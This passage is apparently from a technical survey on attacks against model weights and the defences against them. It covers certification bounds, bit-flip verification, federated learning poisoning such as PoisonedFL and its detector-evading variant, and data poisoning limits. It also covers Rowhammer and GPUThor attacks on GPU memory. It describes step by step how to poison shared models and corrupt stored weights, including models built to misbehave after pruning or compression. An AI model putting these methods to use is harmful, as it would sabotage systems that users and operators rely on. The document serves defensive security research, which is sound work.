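Evans and Tanner also applied the margin bound to ResNet18, an image classifier they had trained to misbehave after pruning. Pruning shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. For one picture, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so by the bound, the parameters must change by at least 0.0032 to alter the prediction.

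| Weights set to zero | ℓ2 size of the change | Largest fall in margin under the bound | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

The prediction changed at a size of 0.0914, about 29 times the limit from the bound. Pruning isn't designed to find the smallest harmful change, so a deliberate attack might succeed with a change anywhere between these two sizes. Evans and Tanner describe the lower limit as provable under their assumptions, but they estimated L from the slopes at the original weights, which isn't enough for a proof, as the example with w₁ × w₂ shows.

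Evans and Tanner made similar estimates for Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The parameter change was low-rank compression, which rebuilds a weight matrix from fewer independent directions than the original 2,560. The margin bound suggested that outputs would stay the same down to about 2,100 directions, and a linear approximation of the exact formula suggested about 1,900. They call the second figure a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

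These estimates describe one layer at a time. Another experiment used a Phi-2 model trained to misbehave after compression. Compressing one matrix in every block to 2,000 directions was enough to trigger the misbehaviour in 99.5% of test cases.

### Why bounds become loose in deep networks

A common way to find L is to bound the effect of each layer separately and multiply the results. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, did this for changes of at most ε to each weight. If only one layer before the last changes, the gap between two classes can shrink by at most the product of four quantities:

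- the limit ε
- the sum of the absolute signals that reach the altered layer
- for each layer between the altered layer and the last, the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit
- the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights in the last layer

If only the last layer changes, the limit is 2ε times the sum of the absolute signals. In the three-class example, this is 2 × 7 × ε = 14ε. Closing a gap of 4 therefore takes an ε of 4/14, or about 0.286, and this threshold is again exact.

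The product becomes loose because it assumes that every layer amplifies the error by its maximum. Suppose ten layers each carry two positive signals. The odd layers double the first signal and halve the second, while the even layers do the reverse. Each layer can double an error, so the product of their limits is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But the layers double each signal five times and halve it five times, so an error leaves the ten layers at its original size. A certificate based on the product would be 1,024 times smaller than necessary.

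If several layers can change, Tsai and colleagues sum terms of this kind, one for each altered layer. They also account for the larger signals that later layers can receive when earlier layers change.

For their ten-layer network, Evans and Tanner avoided much of this looseness by multiplying the later weight matrices together before measuring their product. In the alternating-layer example, this gives the correct factor of 1. The shortcut is safe only if there are no activation functions between the layers. Suppose one layer turns a signal x into x and −x, and the next adds them. The product of the two matrices is zero, so an error in x seems to have no effect. But with ReLU units between the layers, the output is the absolute value of x.

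Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, had published a more detailed method in 2020. It also limits the change to each weight to ε, but follows the possible signals through the network:

1. Calculate the range of values that each unit after the altered weights can receive.
2. If a ReLU unit might be either on or off, enclose its output between two straight lines. For an input y between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). At y = 1, the true output is 1, and the lines allow anything from 0.75 to 1.5.
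3. Combine these lines, layer by layer, into a lower limit for the correct class's logit and an upper limit for every other logit.
4. If the correct class's lower limit is above all the other upper limits, ε is safe. Try larger and smaller values, halving the interval each time, to find the largest ε that passes.

This takes account of which units are on or off, so it can be much tighter than multiplying layer limits. It still loses information by treating the logits separately. Suppose a hidden signal can range from 1 to 3, the correct logit is twice the signal, and the rival logit is the signal plus 0.5. The correct logit is always higher by at least 0.5. But taken separately, the correct logit could be as low as 2 and the rival logit as high as 3.5, so the method can't certify the prediction. When several layers can change, Weng and colleagues use simple ranges for the later layers, which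 lose more of the dependence between signals.

### BFAVerifier: certificates against bit flips

These bounds suit small changes to many weights. For bit flips, *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, which handles networks with integer weights. Its threat model is an attacker who can flip up to a set number of bits in any one weight or bias.

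Checking each possible value separately is slow because an 8-bit parameter can take 162 new values after one to four bit flips, and each requires its own analysis of the network. BFAVerifier instead analyses a whole range of values at once.

In a small example from the paper, a 4-bit weight is −1 step, where a step is 1/7, and it receives a signal of 1. The second class's logit is therefore −0.14, and the first class wins with a logit of 0. Flipping one of the three lower bits changes the weight to −2, −3 or −5 steps. The logit is then between −0.71 and −0.29, so a single calculation shows that none of the three flips changes the prediction. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight to 7 steps and the logit to 1, so the second class wins.

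For each parameter, BFAVerifier proceeds as follows:

1. Find the ranges that contain all the possible altered values, with separate ranges for negative and positive values. A range that includes both signs would give looser limits.
2. Carry the range through the network, using straight-line limits on each unit's output. If the correct class always wins, the parameter is safe.
3. If the result is unclear, split the range in half and test each part, repeating if necessary.

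If the limits are too loose to decide some parameters, BFAVerifier encodes the remaining question as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each altered value has a variable that is 1 if the attacker chooses it and 0 otherwise, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. For ReLU networks, a solver that finishes either finds a successful flip or proves that there is none. This second stage can be slow because the verification problem is NP-complete.

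Using ranges was much faster than checking each altered value separately. In tests on a sample of parameters from 8-bit networks, it took about 15 hours on a graphics processor instead of 488. For 4-bit networks, which have fewer possible flips, it took 14 hours instead of 73. With the splitting step, the faster method proved safe every parameter that the slower one did, and a few more.

### How many cases could BFAVerifier decide?

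The full tests checked every parameter, with up to one, two or four bit flips and a limit of one hour per case. Some networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST. Others came from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, and had about 13,000 parameters each. The table includes only one setting for the small MNIST networks, with 8-bit weights, one flip and no change to the picture.

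| Networks | Cases | Proved safe | Successful flip found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8,280 to 52,460 parameters | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| MNIST, 109,700 parameters | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 129,900 parameters | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

BFAVerifier decided all 2,160 cases for the small MNIST networks. In the setting shown here, it found that an attack exists in most of them, although the paper describes the result as verifying the absence of bit-flip attacks. Network size did not determine the outcome. A network with 28,480 parameters was safe for all 20 pictures, while one with 52,460 had a dangerous flip for every picture.

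ACAS Xu did worst, even though the range analysis cleared at least 98% of its parameters on average for each safety rule. One dangerous parameter is enough for an attack. Each case also covered a set of situations, such as all those where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and the attacker needed only one of them to go wrong.

For the small MNIST networks in the table, the range analysis took between 30 seconds and six minutes on average, and the solver took less than a second. For ACAS Xu, the range analysis took about six minutes, and the solver averaged between four seconds and almost four minutes, depending on the safety rule. For the two larger MNIST networks, the range analysis alone took 12 to 34 minutes on average. Most of the undecided cases for these two networks also allowed small changes to every pixel, which gives the attacker more inputs to choose from.

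Zhang and colleagues also ran the range analysis on networks with up to 6.06 million parameters, but tested at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. These tests do not certify a whole network, because an untested parameter could be dangerous.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate applies to particular inputs, but it can also limit how many errors an attacker can cause across a list. If 90 of 100 pictures have certificates for a given budget, no single parameter change within that budget can alter the predictions for more than ten of the 100. The limit may be lower, since the remaining ten might each require a different change. The certificates don't guarantee anything about inputs outside the list.

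Which changes a certificate covers also depends on how it measures them. Flipping one exponent bit can move a weight far outside any useful ℓ2 limit. BFAVerifier covers large jumps in one integer weight, but not tiny changes to all the weights. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so even if the estimate of 0.0032 were a proven ℓ2 limit, it would allow all of them to move at once by only about 0.000001 each.

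Covering more than one altered parameter would be much harder, because a network with 129,900 parameters has about 8.4 billion pairs of them. Zhang and colleagues leave handling such combinations efficiently to future work, along with floating-point weights. They argue that attacks and tests are more informative for networks with floating-point weights, because an attacker can almost always succeed.

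These methods are far from able to handle current language models. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 60,000 times as large as the largest network that BFAVerifier checked in full, and many such models use floating-point weights. A long answer also depends on hundreds or thousands of token predictions, each with its own margin.

Sometimes the certificate can't exist. Guo and colleagues' attack on a Llama model, for example, rules out any proof that the model's correct MMLU answers would survive every possible single-bit flip. A faster verifier would not help unless someone first made the model more robust or protected the dangerous bits.

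## Do limits on each participant's update stop the attack?

A certificate shows how much change a model can tolerate, but it doesn't prevent larger changes. In federated learning, the server can limit changes to the shared model because it receives every update before applying it. How well this works depends mainly on the share of malicious clients and how much honest clients' updates differ.

### Norm clipping

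Norm clipping, also called norm-bounding, limits the ℓ2 size of each update:

1. The server sets a threshold, such as 1.
2. It calculates the length of each client's update.
3. If an update is too long, the server shrinks it to the threshold without changing its direction. An update of (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Shorter updates stay as they are.
4. The server averages the results.

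Suppose there are 100 equally weighted clients, 20 of them malicious, and each update is limited to length 1. If all 20 send updates of length 1 in the same direction, the malicious part of the average has length 20/100 = 0.2. Sending longer updates doesn't increase this length, and sending updates in different directions reduces it. A single client can no longer ruin the model in one round, as the client that sent −1000 did under the plain mean.

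But the limit applies to each round separately. Over 100 rounds, the malicious clients can add a total push of 20 if they push in the same direction every round. If they choose a new direction at random each round, the total is typically about 2.

The 80 honest clients counteract the attack, but not necessarily four times as strongly as the attacker pushes, because they train on different data and their updates partly cancel. If each honest update has length 1 but only 0.1 of it lies in a shared direction, the honest clients contribute 0.08 to the average in that direction, less than the attacker's 0.2. Their updates may align more as the model gets worse, which can eventually stop the drift.

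Lowering the clipping threshold weakens the attack but also shrinks honest updates, which slows training. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) tests this trade-off with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attack scales each malicious update exactly to the threshold. One malicious client among 20 defeated norm clipping at every threshold that still allowed useful training. However, the attack planted a backdoor, which probably requires a smaller change than causing errors on ordinary inputs.

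### Pushing the same way in every round

Xie and colleagues argued that earlier attacks were weak because the malicious updates from different rounds cancel each other out. To measure this, they ran Fang and colleagues' attack against the trimmed mean on handwritten digits. For most of training, more than 40% of the signs in a malicious update flipped from one round to the next, compared with the 50% expected if the signs were random.

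Their own attack, PoisonedFL, keeps the signs fixed:

1. The attacker picks a plus or minus at random for each parameter and keeps these signs throughout training.
2. In each round, every malicious client sends an update with those signs. The attacker sets the magnitudes using the shared model's recent movement.
3. The attacker checks whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the chosen signs more often than chance would explain. If it doesn't, the server is probably rejecting the updates, so the attacker makes them 30% smaller.

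The attacker doesn't need to know the aggregation rule or see any honest client's data or updates. The attack works by moving the model far in a random direction, because small random changes do little harm.

Xie and colleagues added 240 fake clients to 1,200 honest ones, and the server sampled a tenth of all clients in each round. The table gives error rates on handwritten digits, where guessing would give 90%:

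| Server's rule or defence | No attack | Best of seven earlier attacks | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 8.7% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 6.8% | 75.3% |
| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 4.3% | 88.6% |

FLTrust failed here, although it had mostly resisted XFED. On CIFAR-10, one fake client for every 20 honest ones was enough to defeat every defence tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

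A server could look for clients whose signs never change. Xie and colleagues built such a detector, which accurately identified the original attack. They then adapted the attack so that each fake client flipped a small random share of its signs in every round and made the flipped entries tiny. When about 8% of the signs were flipped, the detector found none of the fake clients, and the attack still ruined the model.

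### Large changes to a few weights

A limit on the total length of an update doesn't control how an attacker distributes that length across parameters. Jin and colleagues' attack concentrates its extra length in very few parameters, and they found that one common type of layer allows much of this concentration.

Batch normalisation layers keep running estimates of the mean and variance of their inputs. If clients send changes to these estimates along with changes to the weights, the estimates make up most of an update's length. In the first round of training a ResNet-18 classifier, the length was about 400 with the estimates and about 20 without them. A threshold loose enough for honest updates of length 400 therefore hardly limits changes to the weights.

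The attack also reinforces itself. Multiplying the weights that feed a normalisation layer by 10 multiplies the variance of the layer's inputs by about 100. In the next round, the updates to the variance estimate are larger, which lets the attacker send a longer update. Separate limits for each layer would remove much of this advantage, although an attacker could still push in a constant direction while staying within those limits.

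Other checks on the whole update also miss such changes. SignGuard compares the proportions of positive and negative entries, but the attack alters fewer than 0.5% of the signs, while Baruch and colleagues' attack alters over 20%. DnC looks for outliers in a random sample of 1,000 parameters, of which at most about five would be altered on average.

*Poisoning with A Pill* (2024) similarly concentrates the changes made by existing attacks in a tiny part of the network. With 10% of clients malicious, this raised the error rate in 23 of 24 tests. When clients had similar data, the average increase was 8.3 percentage points.

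### What robust aggregation guarantees

Rules such as Krum and the median are meant to keep the combined update close to the honest average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, gave this aim a precise form. Let q be the share of malicious clients and ρ² a limit on the expected squared distance between any two honest updates. A rule is robust if

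expected squared distance from the honest average ≤ c × q × ρ²

for some constant c, as long as q stays below a maximum that is itself less than one half. With c = 1, q = 0.2 and ρ = 1, the combined update is typically within about 0.45 of the honest average. If the honest clients agree perfectly, the rule must return exactly their average.

When all honest clients draw their data from the same source, their updates differ only through random noise. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, in this case, training still approaches a point where the honest loss has zero gradient. Their proof assumes that the loss is smooth and that each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which reduces the noise that an attacker can hide in.

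The bound limits how far the parameters can move in a single round, but it doesn't limit the model's errors, because a small, carefully chosen change can still do great damage.

Several popular rules don't meet the definition when clients have different data. Suppose 51 honest clients send 1 and 50 send −1. The average is about 0.01, but the median is 1, and Krum must pick either 1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues ran a test with no malicious clients, in which clients held different handwritten digits and some digits were much rarer than others. Accuracy was 99% with the plain mean but only 90% with Krum and 80% with the median, because these rules ignored the clients that held the rare digits.

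In the mimic attack, every malicious client copies the update of the same honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. No distance test can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. When five of 25 clients were malicious and each client had different data, accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 93% with the plain mean. When the clients had similar data, the attack did little harm under any of these rules.

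Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Using groups of two halves the limit on the squared distance between honest inputs. But if 20% of clients are malicious and each lands in a different group, 40% of the groups will be contaminated. Against the mimic attack, bucketing raised accuracy from 37% to 53% with Krum and from 64% to 79% with the median.

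*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing does not guarantee more similar inputs in the worst case. An unlucky shuffle can put similar clients together, and an attacker can do the most damage in those rounds. The paper instead averages each update with its nearest neighbours, which estimated the honest average more accurately in the paper's experiments.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommended a different rule, centred clipping, for practical use. It limits each update's distance from a reference point, such as the previous combined update, instead of its length. Under the mimic attack it kept accuracy at 92%, even without bucketing. However, its proof covers at most 10% malicious clients, and the right threshold depends on how much honest updates differ, which the server doesn't know.

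### An error that no rule can avoid

When honest clients have different data, a server can't always tell an unusual honest client from a malicious one. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and each client's loss is ½(θ − c)², where c is the value that best fits that client's data. Eighty clients report data with c = 0, and 20 report data with c = 1. The server knows only that up to 20% of clients may be malicious.

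- If all 100 clients are honest, the best value is 0.2.
- If the 20 unusual clients are malicious, the best value is 0.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so whatever value it chooses will be at least 0.1 from the best value in at least one of them, even with more rounds of training.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the squared difference between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean gradient is at most ζ² on average. Then for any training method, there are client losses for which the final model's squared gradient is, on average, at least a constant times qζ². In the example, ζ² is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 when everyone is honest, so qζ² is 0.032. The unavoidable squared gradient is 0.1² = 0.01, about a third of qζ². If every loss curves upwards by at least μ, the final loss also exceeds its minimum by at least a constant times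 qζ²/μ.

Robust rules can match this bound up to a constant, so no other rule could do much better in the worst case. But the bound doesn't apply if a model is flexible enough to fit every honest client's data. The honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the same parameters, so a malicious update stands out more as training nears its end. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach a good solution in this case if the differences between clients shrink fast enough relative to the share of malicious clients.

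They argue that large models usually satisfy this condition. That is plausible for images with clear labels, but less so for next-word prediction on a phone keyboard, because two people may continue the same phrase with different words, and no model can predict both with certainty.

### How many clients would be malicious?

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker controls 10% to 40% of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that this is unrealistic for systems that run on phones. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would need 250 million phones. The paper puts the realistic maximum at 0.1% for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who manipulates updates, which requires breaking into each device.

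Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 phones. Buying them would cost about $2.5 million at the price Shejwalkar and colleagues quote, which is about $25 each. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with enough access to control a tenth of the phones, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably attack the server directly.

Norm clipping is much more effective when only a small share of participants is malicious. If that share is 0.01% and updates are clipped to length 1, malicious participants contribute at most 0.0001 to the average update in a typical round. Over 10,000 rounds in a constant direction, their contributions would add up to about 1, compared with 2,000 for a share of 20%.

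The experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. With up to 1% of clients malicious, attacks on norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean mostly lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a longer test with 0.1% malicious clients and 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than five points under norm clipping and did not fall under the other two rules. Norm clipping also takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates.

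Shejwalkar and colleagues went further and argued that even plain averaging is highly robust at realistic shares:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients with poisoned data | 0.01% sending manipulated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (customer transactions) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives the opposite order for FEMNIST, with a fall of about five points from poisoned data and two from manipulated updates.

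The claim about plain averaging is weaker than the one about norm clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that collapsed late in training could still score well. They also sampled at most 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a sample of 50 includes a malicious client in about one round in 200. A sample of 5,000 phones, the upper end of the estimate in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, would include one in about two rounds in five. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that a single selected attacker is enough to stop an undefended model from learning.

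Xie and colleagues reply that an attacker doesn't need to break into real phones, because software on a laptop can simulate them. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the provider can keep fake accounts out. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how well a server can verify its clients.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that most studies overstate the danger, but they consider a malicious share of 1% to 10% realistic. That is 100 to 1,000 times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for manipulated updates. They surveyed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators and found only three that list a robust aggregation rule, so many systems may lack even simple protection.

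Chen and colleagues understate the risk in one calculation. They put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds in a row at 0.001% if the server picks 10% of clients in each round, which is correct for a single client. But if ten of 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one of them takes part in each of five consecutive rounds is about 13%. Their published experiments cover only backdoors, so they don't show how much damage untargeted attacks would do under the same conditions.

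Small federations need a separate argument, because one malicious hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider an attack from inside such a group unlikely, because the member organisations sign contracts and maintain their systems professionally. If an attacker did get in, the tests with larger malicious shares would be the relevant ones.

### Defences from 2026

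Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, designed a defence that can work even when most clients are malicious. Rules that trust the majority can't do this, so EnCAgg requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. In each round, it works as follows:

1. The server finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and describes each update by its position along them.
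2. It groups updates that lie close together, using the distance between two known honest clients to decide what counts as close.
3. It keeps the group that matches the known honest clients, and sets aside isolated updates that might also be honest.
4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server then groups everything again, so that an isolated honest update can join through these points.
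5. The server averages the real updates in the final honest group.

With no attack, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging. With 10% of clients malicious, its accuracy was 81.0% under Baruch and colleagues' attack and 80.6% under min-max. With 60% of clients malicious, its accuracy stayed above 80%, while most of the other defences fell below 20%.

The 60% figure is an upper limit because each malicious client decided in every round whether to attack or behave honestly. The image tests used only 20 clients, and the attackers didn't know the aggregation rule. An adaptive attacker could try to stay close to the honest group in the two directions the server checks and do damage in others. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

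Shome and Eiers look for traces that compression leaves. Many federated systems already compress updates to save bandwidth, which introduces small errors. Honest training produces a typical mixture of large, small and near-zero values. An attack formula can disturb this mixture, and so change how well the update compresses, even if the update has an ordinary length.

Their defence, CRAFT, has the server compress every update again with its own settings, since a malicious client could lie about the first compression. The server records five measurements for each update, including the size of the error, the change in the number of near-zero values and the compression ratio. It then finds the smallest region that contains the measurements of a majority of clients. If d is a client's distance from the centre of that region, divided by the region's radius, the client's weight is

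1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

A client halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.5, one at the edge gets 0.06, and one at twice that distance gets 0.004. The server uses these weights to calculate a weighted median of the updates.

With nine of 25 clients malicious, CRAFT gave the highest accuracy in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the other 11. The six attacks included PoisonedFL. On CIFAR-10, the extra compression raised the server's time per round from 0.4 to 1.35 seconds.

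CRAFT assumes an honest majority and similar data on every client. Shome and Eiers tested an adaptive attacker who tried several strengths of inner-product manipulation against the full defence and kept the most damaging one. Tuning the strength made little difference on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy further on Fashion-MNIST. The attacker could vary only the strength, so the test doesn't cover one who shapes an update to produce ordinary measurements. A mimic attack would produce them without any shaping, because it copies an honest update and the copy compresses exactly as the original does. However, mimic attacks do serious harm only when clients have different data.

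Some defences don't need known honest clients because they assume that training includes a period without attacks. *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) uses the opening rounds as this period to learn what normal updates look like. It was designed for targeted data poisoning, so its results are weak evidence about untargeted attacks on updates.

### Which parameters can poisoned data produce?

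An attacker who can't manipulate updates may still be able to add poisoned examples to the training data. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) examines whether such examples could make training end at a chosen set of harmful parameters, which a direct parameter attack can supply.

Training can settle at the target only if the total gradient there is zero. With r poisoned examples for every clean one, this requires

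average clean gradient + r × average poisoned gradient = 0

For logistic regression, this condition gives an exact threshold. The dot product of an example's gradient and the parameters is −γ/(1 + e^γ), where γ is the example's margin, and it is never below about −0.278. If the dot product has a positive average a over the clean examples, the poisoned examples can cancel it only if r is at least a/0.278.

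Suppose the target parameters misclassify every clean example with a margin of −3. The average total is then 2.86, so the attacker needs more than ten poisoned examples for every clean one. If the margin is only −0.1, the average total is 0.0525, and about 19 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones are enough. An untargeted attacker should therefore aim for parameters that are wrong by a small margin.

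Meeting the threshold is enough only if the attacker can choose any input values. Limits on those values, such as a valid range for pixels, can raise the threshold. For neural networks, Lu and colleagues search for poisoned examples that bring the total gradient close to zero. An attacker who cannot reach one set of harmful parameters may still be able to reach another.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2024) calculates limits on the parameter values that poisoned training could produce. The method replaces each parameter with an interval and tracks the intervals through training. At each step, it bounds the gradients of the clean examples over all parameters in the intervals, adds the worst effect that the allowed number of poisoned examples could have, and updates the intervals. If every set of parameters in the final intervals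 gives the correct prediction for an input, no allowed poisoning can change that prediction.

Poisoned examples with arbitrary contents could have unlimited gradients, so the method clips each example's gradient, much as a federated server clips updates. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, one of them poisoned, and clipping keeps every gradient entry between −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the poisoned example alone widens each parameter's interval by 0.1 × 2/100 = 0.002 per step, or by 2 after 1,000 steps. Uncertainty about the clean gradients widens it further. In real training, clean examples often correct some of this drift, but simple intervals can't account for that. The guarantees are therefore most useful when training is short or the attacker can poison very few examples.

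## How can stored weights be protected?

To attack a finished model, someone has to change its stored weights. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* lists several ways to do this, including malicious software that controls the operating system, compromised firmware, peripherals that write directly to memory, and physical faults in the memory itself. An attacker with software access can usually set any weight to any value. An attacker who relies on memory faults can change only the bits that the hardware allows, so some published attacks are harder to carry out than they appear.

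### Which bits can really flip?

The best-known memory fault is Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. Repeatedly accessing one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Few cells are weak enough for this to happen, and *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 0.05%. A weak cell also tends to flip in only one direction, so it is useless to an attacker if it already holds the value it would flip to.

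This adds the constraint b̂ᵢ = bᵢ to the optimisation problem for every bit i that can't flip. If weak cells are scattered at random, the chance that a particular bit is in one is about 1 in 2,000, and the chance that two particular bits both are is about 1 in 4 million. An attacker who can influence where the model sits in memory can try more than one placement, but an attack that needs an exact set of bits is still much harder than one that can use many alternative sets.

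Most of the bit searches described earlier do not account for this constraint. In the 16-bit models that Guo and colleagues attacked, at most 62 of the 100 candidate bits were harmful enough on their own. Even with 62 such bits, the chance that at least one sits in a weak cell is only about 3% for a given position in memory. The true chance is probably higher, because the models may contain other dangerous bits besides these 100.

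*DeepHammer* (2020) compared simulated attacks with attacks on real memory. In a simulation that ignored hardware limits, 20 bit flips were enough to break ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When the available memory had few cells weak enough to flip, the real attack still succeeded against two other classifiers, with six and seven flips, but failed against ResNet-20 and VGG-16. ResNet-20 was difficult because it takes up so little memory that the bits an attacker needs to flip rarely fall on weak cells. Large language models take up far more memory, so they don't have this protection.

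Real attacks also cause flips that the attacker didn't choose, because disturbing a row can flip all its weak cells at once. The attacker therefore chooses between groups of flips, and the groups differ from one memory module to the next. Roy and colleagues measured this on three modules from different manufacturers, using OneFlip, an earlier backdoor attack that is meant to change one bit and leave ordinary accuracy intact. The image classifier VGG-16 started with 93.3% accuracy:

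| Memory module | Blocks of memory with weak cells | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1% | 75.2% |
| B | 36.7% | 52.5% |
| C | 60.9% | 66.7% |

When unintended bit flips lower a model's accuracy, they undermine a backdoor attack but help an attacker who wants errors across all inputs. They hinder this untargeted attacker mainly when the attack must stay hidden, since a stray exponent flip can push a weight far out of range or crash the program. The limits of real memory therefore protect more against precise attacks than against crude ones.

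### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. Nvidia's workstation graphics cards appear to use one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the hardware correct one flipped bit in each 16-byte block, and detect but not correct two. Three flips can look like a different single error, so the hardware may change a correct bit and give the program wrong data without warning. On these cards, ECC takes up about 6% of memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

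*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer flips in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. ECC stopped the attack because it produced only about 16 flips per gigabyte, so two flips were very unlikely to fall in the same 16 bytes. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes a July 2025 notice in which Nvidia pointed to ECC as the remedy.

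In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much stronger attack, tested on four Nvidia workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the attack caused between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte. The reported averages imply about 189,000 flips in the parts of memory tested. In 387 cases, two flips fell in the same 16 bytes, and in two cases, three did. ECC would have corrected more than 99% of the flips, but an attacker needs only those it can't correct.

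Lin and colleagues could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. On the A6000, they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each one stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. They also found one silent error, and showed that an ordinary user's program could gain full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that this takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, but the experiments show it only for the A6000.

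An uncorrectable error stops a model but doesn't make it give wrong answers. A silent error could alter a weight, but with one silent error among 94 uncorrectable ones, the attacker has little choice of which weight to alter. The takeover endangers stored weights more because software with full control can overwrite any of them, regardless of which cells are weak.

The attack caused no bit flips on the other cards that Lin and colleagues tested, which used HBM (the memory in most AI servers), GDDR6X or newer versions of GDDR6. Those cards may still be vulnerable, since the attack was designed for one generation of cards.

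Nvidia published new guidance on 21 August, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), which runs a shared computing network for researchers, summarises it. Nvidia still advises customers to turn ECC on, but no longer treats it as enough alone. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem either. Nvidia also advises customers to enable the IOMMU, a hardware feature that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, to review who shares each card, and to use data-centre products where they need more assurance.

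According to the guidance, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. Lin and colleagues report that the version based on a silent error worked even with the IOMMU on. They recommend stronger error-correcting codes, which would take up more memory, and memory chips that count accesses to each row and refresh its neighbours in time.

### Limiting how far a weight can move

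Other defences are designed to limit the damage when bits do flip. A range check records the smallest and largest weight in each layer and rejects any value outside those limits. Clipping replaces such a value with the nearest limit. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1 and a flip turns 0.5 into 32,768, the new value would fail the check. Clipping would replace it with 1, reducing the error from more than 32,000 to 0.5.

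A range check lets a weight change to any value within its layer's range, which can be a large change relative to the weight's original size. If a typical weight is 0.02, changing it to 1 makes it 50 times larger but still passes the check if the layer's range includes 1. Tighter limits of ±0.1 would catch this change, but they would also clip the few weights that are legitimately large. No symmetric limit catches a sign flip, because −0.5 is in range whenever 0.5 is. Guo and colleagues required every changed weight to stay in range and still disabled all seven of their 16-bit language models with one bit flip each.

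Storing weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) has much the same effect as clipping. Almost every code represents a value within the layer's normal range, so a range check would reject almost nothing. One bit flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps, about half the range. This helps a little, since some of Guo and colleagues' attacks on INT8 weights needed up to seven flips, but most still needed only one.

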